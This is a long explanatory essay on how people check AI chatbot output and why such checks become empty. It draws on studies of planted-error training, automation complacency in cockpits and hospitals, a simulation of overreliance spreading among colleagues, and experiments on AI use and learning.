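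The researchers sent fake emails to staff with and without training to compare their clicks. The trial therefore measured what the lessons added, not whether receiving fake emails makes people more careful, so it does not show that planted errors are useless. Staff also had very little practice. They received ten fake emails in eight months, whereas the office worker in the earlier example would meet about 170 planted errors in the same period.

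The phishing lesson also reached people at a bad moment, when they had clicked on a link expecting something else and had good reason to close the page. Someone checking a chatbot's summary has asked for it and is about to use it, so she may be more willing to read a correction. She can also compare the summary with a source, while the recipient of a phishing email often has to judge it by its appearance and sender. Criminals also design phishing emails to fool careful readers, whereas a chatbot's mistakes are not designed to fool anyone, though some are just as hard to spot.

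### Setting up the practice

No published study appears to have planted errors in ordinary users' chatbot work over several months. A trainer who wants to try this has to base several choices on evidence from other kinds of work.

Planting an error in one item out of ten is a reasonable starting point, but that rate is only a guess. There also have to be enough planted errors to cover every kind the trainer cares about. If five a week are divided equally among dates, quotations, calculations, misread sources and omissions, the worker sees only one of each per week. The letter-search experiments suggest that practice will not help workers catch kinds of error the trainer leaves out, so it may be better to concentrate on the two or three kinds that would do the most harm.

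Planted errors should be about as obvious as real ones. A misspelled name or a date in the year 2206 teaches proofreading, because the reader can catch it without opening a source. A better exercise is a correct summary with the registration deadline moved by a week. The best material is probably an up-to-date collection of mistakes the organisation's own chatbot has made, with the correct answer beside each.

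The trainer should reveal each planted error once the trainee has given a verdict, and show her the source passage that proves it wrong. Revealing it earlier would do the check for her, and she would have forgotten her reasoning by the time she read an end-of-month report. If errors are rare, telling her every time an output has no error could backfire by strengthening her expectation that there is nothing to find.

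Keeping planted errors out of finished work is the hardest part. If the worker misses one planted error in five, one a week gets past her, which is more than the 0.9 real errors she would encounter in that time. The training would make the organisation's work worse unless something removed the missed errors before the work was sent out. For their study of radiologists, Evans and colleagues gave the inserted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from official interpretation. They call the process challenging, although the hospital had a well-controlled record system. An office where people paste text from a browser into emails has no comparable barrier.

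A separate practice session avoids the danger. On Monday, the community centre's manager could give the volunteer ten short summaries, five of which contain an error, along with the official pages and an answer sheet to open afterwards. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, a concentrated burst of targets worked as well as scattered ones. But that burst came in the middle of the search it was meant to improve, and a Monday session might do little to improve how the volunteer checks a leaflet on Thursday. She would also know that she was being tested, so the session could improve how she checks and judges a summary, but not build the habit of starting a check unprompted.

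Practice of either kind can teach the wrong thing. If the trainer always changes a number, people may learn to check the numbers and skim the rest. They may also learn to recognise the trainer's style, for example if the altered sentences are a little clumsier than the chatbot's own. Having several people write the errors would help, and so would using real errors.

Planted errors may also make people too suspicious. The students searching for letters rarely reported a target that wasn't there, but a T is easy to tell from an L when you look straight at it. Whether a summary is misleading is often debatable, so a worker who expects one output in ten to be wrong may start rejecting sound ones. The practice material should therefore include correct outputs that look doubtful, such as a surprising statistic that the source confirms, and the trainer should correct anyone who rejects them.

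Finally, staff may resent the exercise if they find out their manager has been feeding them false information. The screeners who found fake threats engaging knew the system existed, and the radiologists had agreed in writing to take part in a study. A trainer can likewise tell people in advance that some outputs will contain planted errors, without saying which ones. Keeping the early results out of performance reviews would also be wise, since people who fear a bad score have a reason to flag anything doubtful and leave the decision to someone else.

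## Keeping a routine check from becoming empty

A well-chosen cue and practice on planted errors may get the volunteer to open the election website every time she sees a date. But after a few hundred dates, she might glance at the page without taking it in and approve the leaflet. A check like this is empty because her verdict would have been the same whatever the page showed. In one respect it is worse than no check, because a colleague who knows that she opened the page will assume the date is right.

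A routine check would stay useful if people started it by habit and carried it out deliberately, but repetition tends to make both the starting and the checking automatic. The best evidence comes from aviation and medicine, where people have repeated the same checks for decades.

### Attention that goes elsewhere

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The Berlin students who became more thorough had practiced and also experienced a failure, so their results are compatible with this conclusion. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency appears when other work competes for a person's attention.

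An early experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues shows why they stress competing work. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe it as the first empirical evidence of complacency. Non-pilots used a flight simulator with three tasks: keeping a moving marker on target, managing fuel and watching the engine gauges for faults. They detected over 70% of the faults when they watched the gauges themselves. They detected far fewer when an automated system watched the gauges and they had to catch the faults it missed while still doing the other two tasks by hand. The drop disappeared when supervising the automated system was their only task.

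The automation's reliability also affects how well people check it. According to Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people with several tasks were most complacent when the automation was highly and consistently reliable. In another experiment they review, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

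Eye tracking has confirmed that people who miss a machine's errors look less at the part of the screen that shows what the machine is doing. Two studies tried moving that part to the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem. Attention can also drift away from the work. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots thought more about unrelated things when the automation was doing more and they had nothing to do. It is unclear whether complacency leads to mind wandering or results from it.

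An office worker who checks a summary while replying to messages is in a similar position to the people with three tasks, although none of the participants was reading a chatbot's answers. Closing her messages for five minutes may help her more than another reminder to be careful.

### How much checking is too little

Researchers disagree about when to call someone complacent. Many have counted missed or late detections of a machine's errors. Merritt and colleagues point out that inferring complacency only from these failures is somewhat circular, because it defines complacency by its supposed result. This measure would also miss a worker who never checks anything, for as long as the AI happened to be right. Other researchers compare how often a person monitors the machine with an optimal rate, which someone first has to work out.

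A simple calculation shows what this involves. A check is worth its time if

e × d × h > c

where e is the chance that the output contains a harmful error, d is the chance that the check catches it, h is the harm it would do, measured in minutes of lost time, and c is the length of the check in minutes. Suppose 2% of outputs contain such an error, and a three-minute check catches 90% of them. The check pays if an error would cost more than 3 / (0.02 × 0.9), or about 167 minutes. On these figures, an employee who doesn't verify the opening hours of a café is behaving sensibly. One who doesn't verify a deadline on 500 leaflets is complacent, even if the deadline turns out to be right.

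However, the calculation assumes that d is known, and d falls when a check becomes empty. Counting how often people look at a source doesn't reveal that fall, since some of the Berlin students opened every reading they needed and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

### Checklists in the cockpit

In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with its pressurisation system set to manual, as maintenance staff had apparently left it. The crew should have switched it back to automatic, but they missed the setting in their preflight procedures, the checklist before starting the engines and the checklist after takeoff. They then misread a warning and lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

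Dismukes and Berman begin *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010) with this accident, then examine how such checks fail on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation from the prescribed procedures, however minor. He counted 899, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 monitoring, and 314 the main work of operating the aircraft.

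In 43 of the checklist cases, a pilot answered without looking at the item, answered before looking, or reported an item as correct when it was not. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) illustrate how natural this can feel with an imagined captain who glances over a panel of six switches and two rotary selectors and thinks it looks right. When the first officer reads "Pressurization?", the captain's eyes go to one of the selectors and he replies "Set".

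Dismukes and Berman suggest two explanations, which they call plausible but somewhat speculative. A pilot may answer from memory, confusing setting the switch today with having set it on hundreds of earlier flights. Or he may look straight at the switch and think he sees it in its usual position because he expects it to be there. Both explanations fit Logan's account, in which performing a task automatically means remembering an answer. If either is right, repetition has made the pilot's conclusion automatic, as well as his starting the check, and he draws that conclusion from previous flights.

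The crews, or others such as air traffic controllers, corrected only 18% of all deviations from procedure. The rate was 14% for deviations involving checklists and 6% for those involving monitoring. Pilots omitted a required verification 113 times, and only one of those omissions was corrected. On the 31 flights for which the researchers traced the consequences, 89% of the deviations had no discernible effect except to weaken a safeguard. Pilots therefore got almost no sign that their checking had deteriorated, and Dismukes and Berman think that checking habits can erode slowly without the pilot noticing.

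As an aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the monitoring pilot is required to call out that there are 1,000 feet to go, but this call had largely become a response to an automatic chime. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots failed to make it properly about a third of the time, often because they waited for the chime. If someone has programmed the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound, so a pilot who waits for it no longer provides an independent check. Nor does a worker who examines a figure only when her software highlights it.

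The study doesn't show that cockpit checks are usually empty. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and the researchers estimated that pilots departed from procedure in probably well under 1% of the cases where they could have. Only one observer was on each flight, and he judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, so he may have missed some empty checks and counted some real ones as empty.

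### Two nurses and one syringe

Many hospitals require a second person to check medicines. In an independent double check, each nurse checks the drug, the dose and the patient's chart without hearing what the other found. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the second some of the answer, for example by saying "This is five millilitres, can you check it?" The second nurse is then likely to see five millilitres because they are looking for it.

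At a children's hospital in Sydney, trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in 2016. Another researcher, who did not know which doses had received a double check, compared the observers' records with the patients' charts to find errors. The hospital's rules required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses gave 92.5% of these a primed check and only 1% an independent one. The rest received an incomplete check or none.

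The required double checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. These figures count every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors of timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

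For the other 1,577 doses, a double check was optional, and nurses chose to do one about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower when they did than when they didn't. A nurse who asks for a check because she is unsure may direct her colleague to a real doubt, whereas a compulsory check can become a formality. But nurses chose which doses to double-check, so those doses may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Independent checks were so rare that the study could not show whether they work.

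Other research hasn't settled the matter. In a simulation with planted errors, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check noticed the errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single-check. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

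People who check AI output are nearly always primed, because they read the chatbot's answer before they open the source. The volunteer sees "21 October" in the leaflet and then looks for that date on the official page. She could make the check more independent by covering the date, finding the deadline on the page and writing it down before comparing the two.

### Warnings that fade into the background

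Security warnings have the same problem. Someone may read a warning about an unsafe website the first time but click it away without reading it the fiftieth. Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated stimulus habituation. A chatbot's reminder to check its answers seems especially likely to cause it, because the reminder appears in the same place and in the same words whether the answer is right or wrong.

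Such reminders may not work well even when they are new. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an example to see which ones affect people's choices. Cues to verify AI search results did not make people more likely to do so. People were more likely to verify information when they already doubted it, and less likely when its sources seemed highly credible.

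The experiment measured whether cues worked but not whether their effect faded, so it is not evidence of habituation. Knor and colleagues warn that verification cues may even reduce scrutiny. One possible reason is that a link labelled "check the source" suggests that the source supports the answer, so people may trust the answer as if they had checked it.

### A model of how a workforce stops checking

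A person who stops checking may also influence colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explores this with a computer simulation of 400 "users", each a set of simple decision rules. Its numbers don't estimate what happens in real offices.

At each of 100 steps, every simulated user faces a task and either solves it alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or verifies the answer. Each option has a value, roughly the expected quality of the result minus the effort, and users usually but not always choose the option with the highest value. They also keep a running estimate of how often the AI is correct, partly correct or wrong. Their trust in it is

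trust = P(correct) + ½ × P(partly correct)

Users learn whether an answer is correct only if they verify it. If they accept it unchecked, they still adjust their estimate of the AI's reliability upward, but by less than they would adjust it after checking.

Suppose a user's experience so far amounts to eight correct answers, one partly correct and one wrong, which gives a trust of 8.5/10, or 0.85. The next answer is wrong. If she verifies it, she counts a second wrong answer, and her trust falls to 8.5/11, or 0.77. If she accepts it, she may record it as partly correct and give it less weight, say 0.3 of an answer. Her trust then falls only to 8.65/10.3, or 0.84. (These weights are illustrative.) Because she still trusts the AI, she is likely to accept the next answer too and miss another chance to learn that it makes mistakes.

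Colleagues can speed up this loop. In one version of the model, seeing others accept unchecked answers makes a user more likely to do the same. It adds s × π to the value of accepting, where s is the strength of the social pull and π is the share of her contacts who accepted unchecked answers at the previous step, weighted by their influence. If s is 0.3 and half of her contacts accept, the added value is 0.15. At the model's standard setting for how decisively users choose, this multiplies the odds of accepting rather than verifying by e^(10 × 0.15), or about 4.5. If that pressure raises the share of contacts who accept to 80%, the multiplier becomes e^(10 × 0.24), or about 11.

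With a poor AI and hard tasks, verification fell from 29% of choices with no social pull to 0.2% when the strength of that pull (s) was 0.6. The decline was smooth, and Biswas points out that in a real workplace a gradual decline would be harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

Biswas then tried three remedies with s at 0.3, where users verified only 4% of the time. Letting users see others verifying raised this to 100%, reducing the social pull to accept raised it to 17%, and making verification easier raised it to 12%. Biswas concludes that changing what people see their colleagues do works better than making checks easier. But the comparison was uneven, because the pull towards verifying in the first remedy was more than three times as strong as the pull towards accepting. Weaker versions of that remedy only partly restored verification. Biswas also found in a sensitivity analysis that,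 with a poor AI and hard tasks, the effort of verifying affected overreliance more than any other factor tested.

The model also leaves out empty checks, because it assumes that users who verify an answer always learn the truth. An employee who opens the source without reading it would spend much of the effort of verifying but learn no more than if she had accepted the answer. If an employer displays how many checks each team has done, employees might therefore open more sources without reading any more of them.

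### Making people think during the check

Some remedies, which researchers call cognitive forcing, make a person think before she can accept an answer. The software may ask for her own answer or make her wait before showing the AI's. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that such designs reduced overreliance more than showing people explanations of the AI's advice. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

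The design takes extra time and annoys some workers, who may type a random answer to get past it. The experiment doesn't show that people would keep thinking first once the software stopped making them. A worker who does commit to an answer first should write it outside the chat, so the chatbot can't copy any mistake in it.

Another approach is to require a verification step. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave 477 people an AI assistant that spread misinformation, and varied how conversational its style was. Some people had no verification feature, some saw only a cue that verification was possible, some could choose to use the feature, and some had to use it. A more conversational style increased trust, but people who acted on the verification feature found the information less credible.

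That was the right response here, but the assistant was misleading in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether the feature would also make people doubt accurate answers. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, notes that the experiment found no difference in how much control people felt they had, and cautions against assuming that more user action means more learning. A compulsory step takes time on every answer, including trivial ones, and after enough repetitions people may complete it as automatically as they once clicked "accept".

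Varying the prompt may slow that process. The trainer should vary only what the person has to report, because changing the cue or the first step could weaken the trigger. On Monday the form might ask for the deadline on the official page, and on Tuesday for the groups of voters it applies to. Someone has to keep writing new questions, and there is little reason to expect the benefit to last once the new questions stop.

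The question should also be one people can't answer from memory. Some airline checklists require the pilot to read out the value of a setting, and Dismukes and Berman counted it as a departure from procedure when a pilot just said "set". They recommend specifying a separate response for each component of a checklist item. Similarly, "What date does the official page give?" is a better question than "Have you checked the date?"

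Berman also saw pilots slow themselves down. One first officer pointed at each item on the overhead panel as he called it out, which focused both pilots' attention on it. Another set up a change in the flight computer and paused so the captain could verify it before it took effect. Pointing at the date on the website and then the date in the leaflet would take the volunteer a few seconds. Dismukes and Berman did not measure whether these techniques reduced errors.

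Having a second person check costs much more, and the Sydney nurses show how easily that check can become a formality. An office can keep the second check independent by sending the colleague the AI's output and the source without the first person's comments or verdict. The colleague also needs to feel free to object. First officers who were monitoring corrected 12.1% of the captain's departures from procedure, while captains who were monitoring corrected 27.9% of the first officer's. A junior employee may be similarly reluctant to tell her manager that he has approved a bad summary.

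Adding a second checker doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. It also doesn't improve how the first person checks, so the protection ends when the second person leaves. The first person may even check less carefully while relying on the second.

Another remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as a well-established way to prevent complacency in people supervising machines. The manager who uses AI to reconcile invoices could do one month in twelve himself, chosen at random. He would lose the time the AI saves that month, but he would see again what the files look like and where they go wrong. Doing this once would probably not be enough, since the method depends on returning control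 repeatedly.

### Signs of an empty check

An empty check feels like a real one, so the person doing it may not notice that it is empty. Questionnaires are therefore a limited substitute for watching what people do. Merritt and colleagues developed one on attitudes to monitoring machines. Among 475 people online, the answers correlated moderately with how often they said they would monitor a machine in imagined situations, but neither measure recorded whether anyone actually looked.

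If work records show people spending less time on each item and also finding fewer errors, their checks may be becoming empty. Both changes can have harmless causes, since practice makes people faster at finding the right page and the AI may have improved. The combination is more worrying if the tasks and the AI model have stayed the same, and even more so if a check now takes less time than loading and reading the source.

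Accepting nearly every output is another sign, but only over a long enough period. Suppose a worker checks 50 outputs a week, and 2% contain an error. Even if she catches every error, she will find none in about 36% of weeks (0.98^50), but the chance that she finds none in four weeks is only about 2% (0.98^200). So if the 2% is roughly right, a month without a correction is a good reason to look more closely at how she checks. A manager who doesn't know the error rate can have someone else recheck a sample of what she accepted, or plant errors and track how many she catches.

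The third sign is a record that doesn't show what the person examined. "Checked, OK" could describe a careful comparison or a glance. A useful note gives the source, the passage and the value found there, such as "state election site, registration page, 7 October". But a hurried worker could copy the date from the AI's output, so the form should also require something that appears only in the source, such as the date the page was last updated. She might still copy that detail without comparing the deadlines, but she would have to open the page to find it.

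## Weighing what offloading costs people who are still learning

A student can open the right page every time, read it attentively and still not know whether a chatbot's answer is correct, because she has never learned the subject. Suppose the chatbot tells her that 2/3 + 1/4 = 3/7. Someone who has practised fractions may sense a mistake at once, since 3/7 is smaller than 2/3 and adding 1/4 cannot make a number smaller. A student who has always asked a chatbot for such sums has no more reason to doubt 3/7 than the right answer, 11/12.

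### Why checking takes knowledge

The concern about learners assumes that judging an answer usually takes some of the knowledge needed to produce it. If so, people who never acquire that knowledge won't learn to judge answers either. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason for studying AI in schools. AI makes mistakes that are hard to predict, so its users have to check its output, and they may be unable to do so if they never learned the underlying skill.

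People can sometimes check output without knowing the subject. The volunteer can correct a registration deadline without knowing any election law, because an official page states the date. A pupil who cannot solve an equation can still substitute the chatbot's solution and see whether the two sides match. Knowledge matters more when there is nothing simple to compare the output with, as when someone has to judge whether an argument holds or whether a program will work in unusual cases. Many of the workers Lee and colleagues surveyed found output hard to inspect for this reason.

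Checking is also less worthwhile for people who know little about a subject, because they catch fewer errors. In the earlier calculation, a three-minute check that caught 90% of errors was worthwhile if an error would waste more than 167 minutes. If a learner's check catches only 30% of the same errors (an invented figure), an error must waste more than 3 / (0.02 × 0.3), or 500 minutes, to justify the check.

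Most experiments on AI and learning measure how well people perform without AI, not whether they catch its errors. A loss of skill in these experiments is therefore only indirect evidence that people have become worse at checking AI output.

### Mathematics practice with a chatbot

Bastani and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on a set of problems and then took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer.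 Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version of the study, gives the scores behind its widely quoted percentages. Pupils without AI averaged about 28 points out of 100 on the practice problems and 32 on the exam. Open chat raised practice scores by about 14 points, or 48%, but lowered exam scores by about 5 points, or 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 36 points, or 127%, but pupils who used it did about as well on the exam as those who had only their books.

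GPT Base was often wrong, so this is one of the few learning experiments that provides evidence about checking. The researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of cases and made an arithmetic error in 8%. Pupils knew arithmetic fairly well, so if they were checking, they should have caught more of the arithmetic errors than of the wrong methods. But both kinds of error seemed to lower their practice scores by similar amounts, which suggests that they were copying the answers. The study cannot show whether they were unable to find the errors or unwilling to look for them.

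GPT Base's wrong answers do not seem to explain the lower exam scores. If it had taught pupils faulty methods, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems it got wrong, but the researchers found no sign of this. They conclude that the main cause was missed practice. If they are right, better models are unlikely to solve the problem, because a model that is always right makes copying more attractive and gives pupils no more practice. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning outcomes between versions of ChatGPT, although the later version was better at reasoning.

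The pupils also misjudged how AI had affected their learning and exam results. Those who used open chat did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. Those who used the tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, but they had not. A teacher who asks pupils whether AI is helping them learn may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

Two features of the design limit what a school can conclude. GPT Tutor withheld answers and also had the correct solutions, so the experiment cannot show which of the two protected the pupils. Practice scores also counted towards final grades, which gave pupils with open chat a reason to copy. A teacher who marks only unaided work might see less copying, but the researchers did not test this.

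### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States to test whether even ten or fifteen minutes with AI changes what people do without it.

In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a chat window running GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the window and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. People who had been given the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

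Much of this gap may come from how the researchers chose whom to count. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%).

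Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI has no effect on anyone. In each group, three-quarters of the people can do fractions and solve 75% of the last problems, while the rest can't and solve 10%. Removing the weaker quarter from only the control group raises its average to 75%, while the AI group averages 0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 10, or about 59%. The selection flaw alone would produce a gap of 16 points, almost as large as the one the researchers found.

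Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and designed a second experiment, with 667 people, to avoid it. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those results to decide whom to leave out. They removed similar shares of the two groups (11.7% and 12.9%). They also gave the control group a side panel with worked examples and took it away before the final problems, so that both groups had the same kind of interruption.

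The gap shrank to six points. People who had been given the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. They also skipped 10% of the problems, compared with 7%, a difference that may be due to chance. Because skipped problems counted as unsolved, skipping could account for up to half of the gap. On the problems people attempted, the success rates were about 79% and 83%.

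The losses appeared mainly among people who had asked for answers. Of the 308 people analysed in the AI group, 61% reported using it mainly for that purpose, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The remaining 12%, who reported not using the AI at all, solved 89%. Because people chose how to use the AI, these results don't establish that hints are safe or that answers are harmful. Not using the AI is unlikely to have improved anyone's skill with fractions, so the people who didn't use it were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of those who asked for hints. The groups had similar scores on the easy problems at the beginning, but such problems can miss differences in ability.

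The third experiment used reading comprehension, which is closer to critical evaluation. In one problem, an anthropologist claims that chemical traces in old bones show an early shift to maize farming, and two archaeologists object that eating fish could leave similar traces. Participants had to choose how the archaeologists would describe the claim. They did five such problems with or without AI, then three more without it. The AI group solved 76% of the last three, and the control group solved 89%. The AI group also skipped more of them (8% against 1%), with any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. The researchers analysed only 168 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

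Giving up early would matter for checking because long routines, such as comparing a year's invoices with a folder of files, are easy to abandon. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might make people give up early. Once people are used to answers that arrive in seconds, working without AI may feel slower and harder. And people who don't attempt problems without AI never find out what they are capable of. The second reason fits the survey by Lee and colleagues, in which workers with more confidence in their own ability reported somewhat more critical thinking.

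However, the researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The results also don't show that anyone lost a skill. The control group practiced more on similar problems just before the test, and that alone could explain a small advantage.

### Programmers who met fewer errors

One experiment measured a skill very close to checking. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. According to InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year, and none of them knew Trio. They completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, then took a quiz.

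The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes instead of 25, but this difference may be due to chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and work out why. Programmers need the same ability to review AI-written code. However, participants did not review an AI's work in the quiz, so the results support the premise about checking only indirectly.

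The programmers without AI also ran into more errors. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they met significantly more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them understand the library. This resembles the Berlin experiments, in which students who had seen an automated aid fail later checked it better than those who had only heard that it could fail. An assistant that prevents errors spares beginners frustration, but it also takes away their chance to learn to recognize and trace them.

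How much people learned was again related to how they used the assistant. Participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The whole experiment had only 52 people, so each figure comes from a small number of programmers, and they chose their own way of working. Those who were more curious about the new library may have asked more questions, and they might have learned more even without an assistant.

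### What students remembered after 45 days

Tests on the same day can miss effects that appear later. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui gave 120 business undergraduates at a large Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. He randomly assigned them to use either ChatGPT or traditional sources such as textbooks, library databases and ordinary web searches. The students who came back 45 days later took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions.

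The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% correctly and the traditional group 68.5%. The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the task, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 11 percentage points to 6.5, so study time statistically accounted for roughly 40% of it. The rest may reflect shallower study, though using ChatGPT also partly determined how long people studied.

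The trial is less conclusive than its design suggests. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Nobody monitored whether the traditional group avoided AI, although undetected use would probably have made the gap smaller. Each student presented one topic but was tested on all of them, and the paper is unclear about how much students had studied the other topics. Barcaui also didn't test students at the end of the two weeks, so the ChatGPT group may have forgotten more or may have learned less in the first place. His curves show that group forgetting faster, but he set both groups' starting point at 100%. The difference matters to teachers because extra revision might help students who forgot a topic, while those who never understood it would have to learn it again.

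### Correlations and brain scans

Two studies that people often cite as proof of cognitive decline are weaker evidence than any of these trials. Gerlich (2025) studied 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking. The link was strongest among the youngest participants, and offloading statistically mediated it. But people who find critical thinking difficult may turn to AI more often, which would produce the same pattern even if AI did no harm.

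Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no help. Connectivity between brain regions was lower the more outside help people had, and in the first session 83% of the chatbot users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. A published comment by Kohrs and colleagues (2026) identified problems in the analysis and reporting. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the study, treats the results as suggestive at most. Even if the recordings are accurate, lower activity during a task does not show that a person has become less able to do it alone. People also have little reason to remember sentences they didn't compose, so the failure to quote is better evidence of how they wrote that essay than of any lasting change.

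Some older research on offloading is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember information less well if they expect to be able to look it up later. Writers on AI still cite this "Google effect", and Barcaui uses it to support his hypothesis. But Margondai and colleagues note that parts of the result have repeatedly failed to replicate.

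### Offloading that leaves learning intact

Research on earlier tools gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a meta-analysis of more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That result is less relevant to learners because it concerns ageing and technology in general. It may also arise because people in good mental health find technology easier to use. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might differ from earlier tools because it can take over composing and reasoning, while a person using a calculator still decides what to calculate. They regard this as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

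AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those without help improved by 1.85%. The gains from ChatGPT's help did not differ reliably from the gains from help written by human tutors. Comparing AI help with no help favours AI more than the comparison in the Turkish school did, because pupils without AI there had their books and notes.

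Whether offloading does harm depends on what a person is supposed to be learning. A chemistry student who uses a calculator to divide two masses still has to decide which masses to divide, so she practises the chemistry. A younger pupil who uses the calculator for a worksheet on division doesn't practise division. A nursing student might let AI lay out a leaflet for diabetic patients, but if she will later have to judge whether such leaflets give safe advice, she needs to work out the advice herself while she is learning. A teacher can identify the judgement that students must eventually make alone, and have them do the work that teaches it themselves.

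Offloading can free effort for harder work, as its defenders often argue, but the learner then has to do that work. Barcaui's ChatGPT group saved an average of 2.6 hours and did not put that time into the topic. Shen and Tamkin's programmers saved hardly any time. A teacher who wants students to gain from offloading would have to set the harder task too, such as a critique of the sources as well as the summary that AI has made easier.

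### Showing learners how they use AI

If the harm comes from asking for answers, a teacher or designer could try to reduce those requests without banning the AI. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested two ways to do this with 704 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants practised on ten fraction problems and then solved six more without help. During practice, most had an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if someone explicitly asked.

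After each practice problem, an AI gave one group short written feedback. The feedback described how the person had used the assistant on that problem, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding next time. It did not tell people to ask for less help. A second group earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. A third group had both the feedback and the points, a fourth had the assistant with neither, and a fifth had no AI.

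Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the complete answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47). The change looks smaller in percentages. On average, people without feedback asked for the answer to about 16% of the problems, and people with feedback to about 12%. People with feedback scored about 66% on the final test, compared with about 60% for people without it. The points had no clear effect on requests for answers or on test scores.

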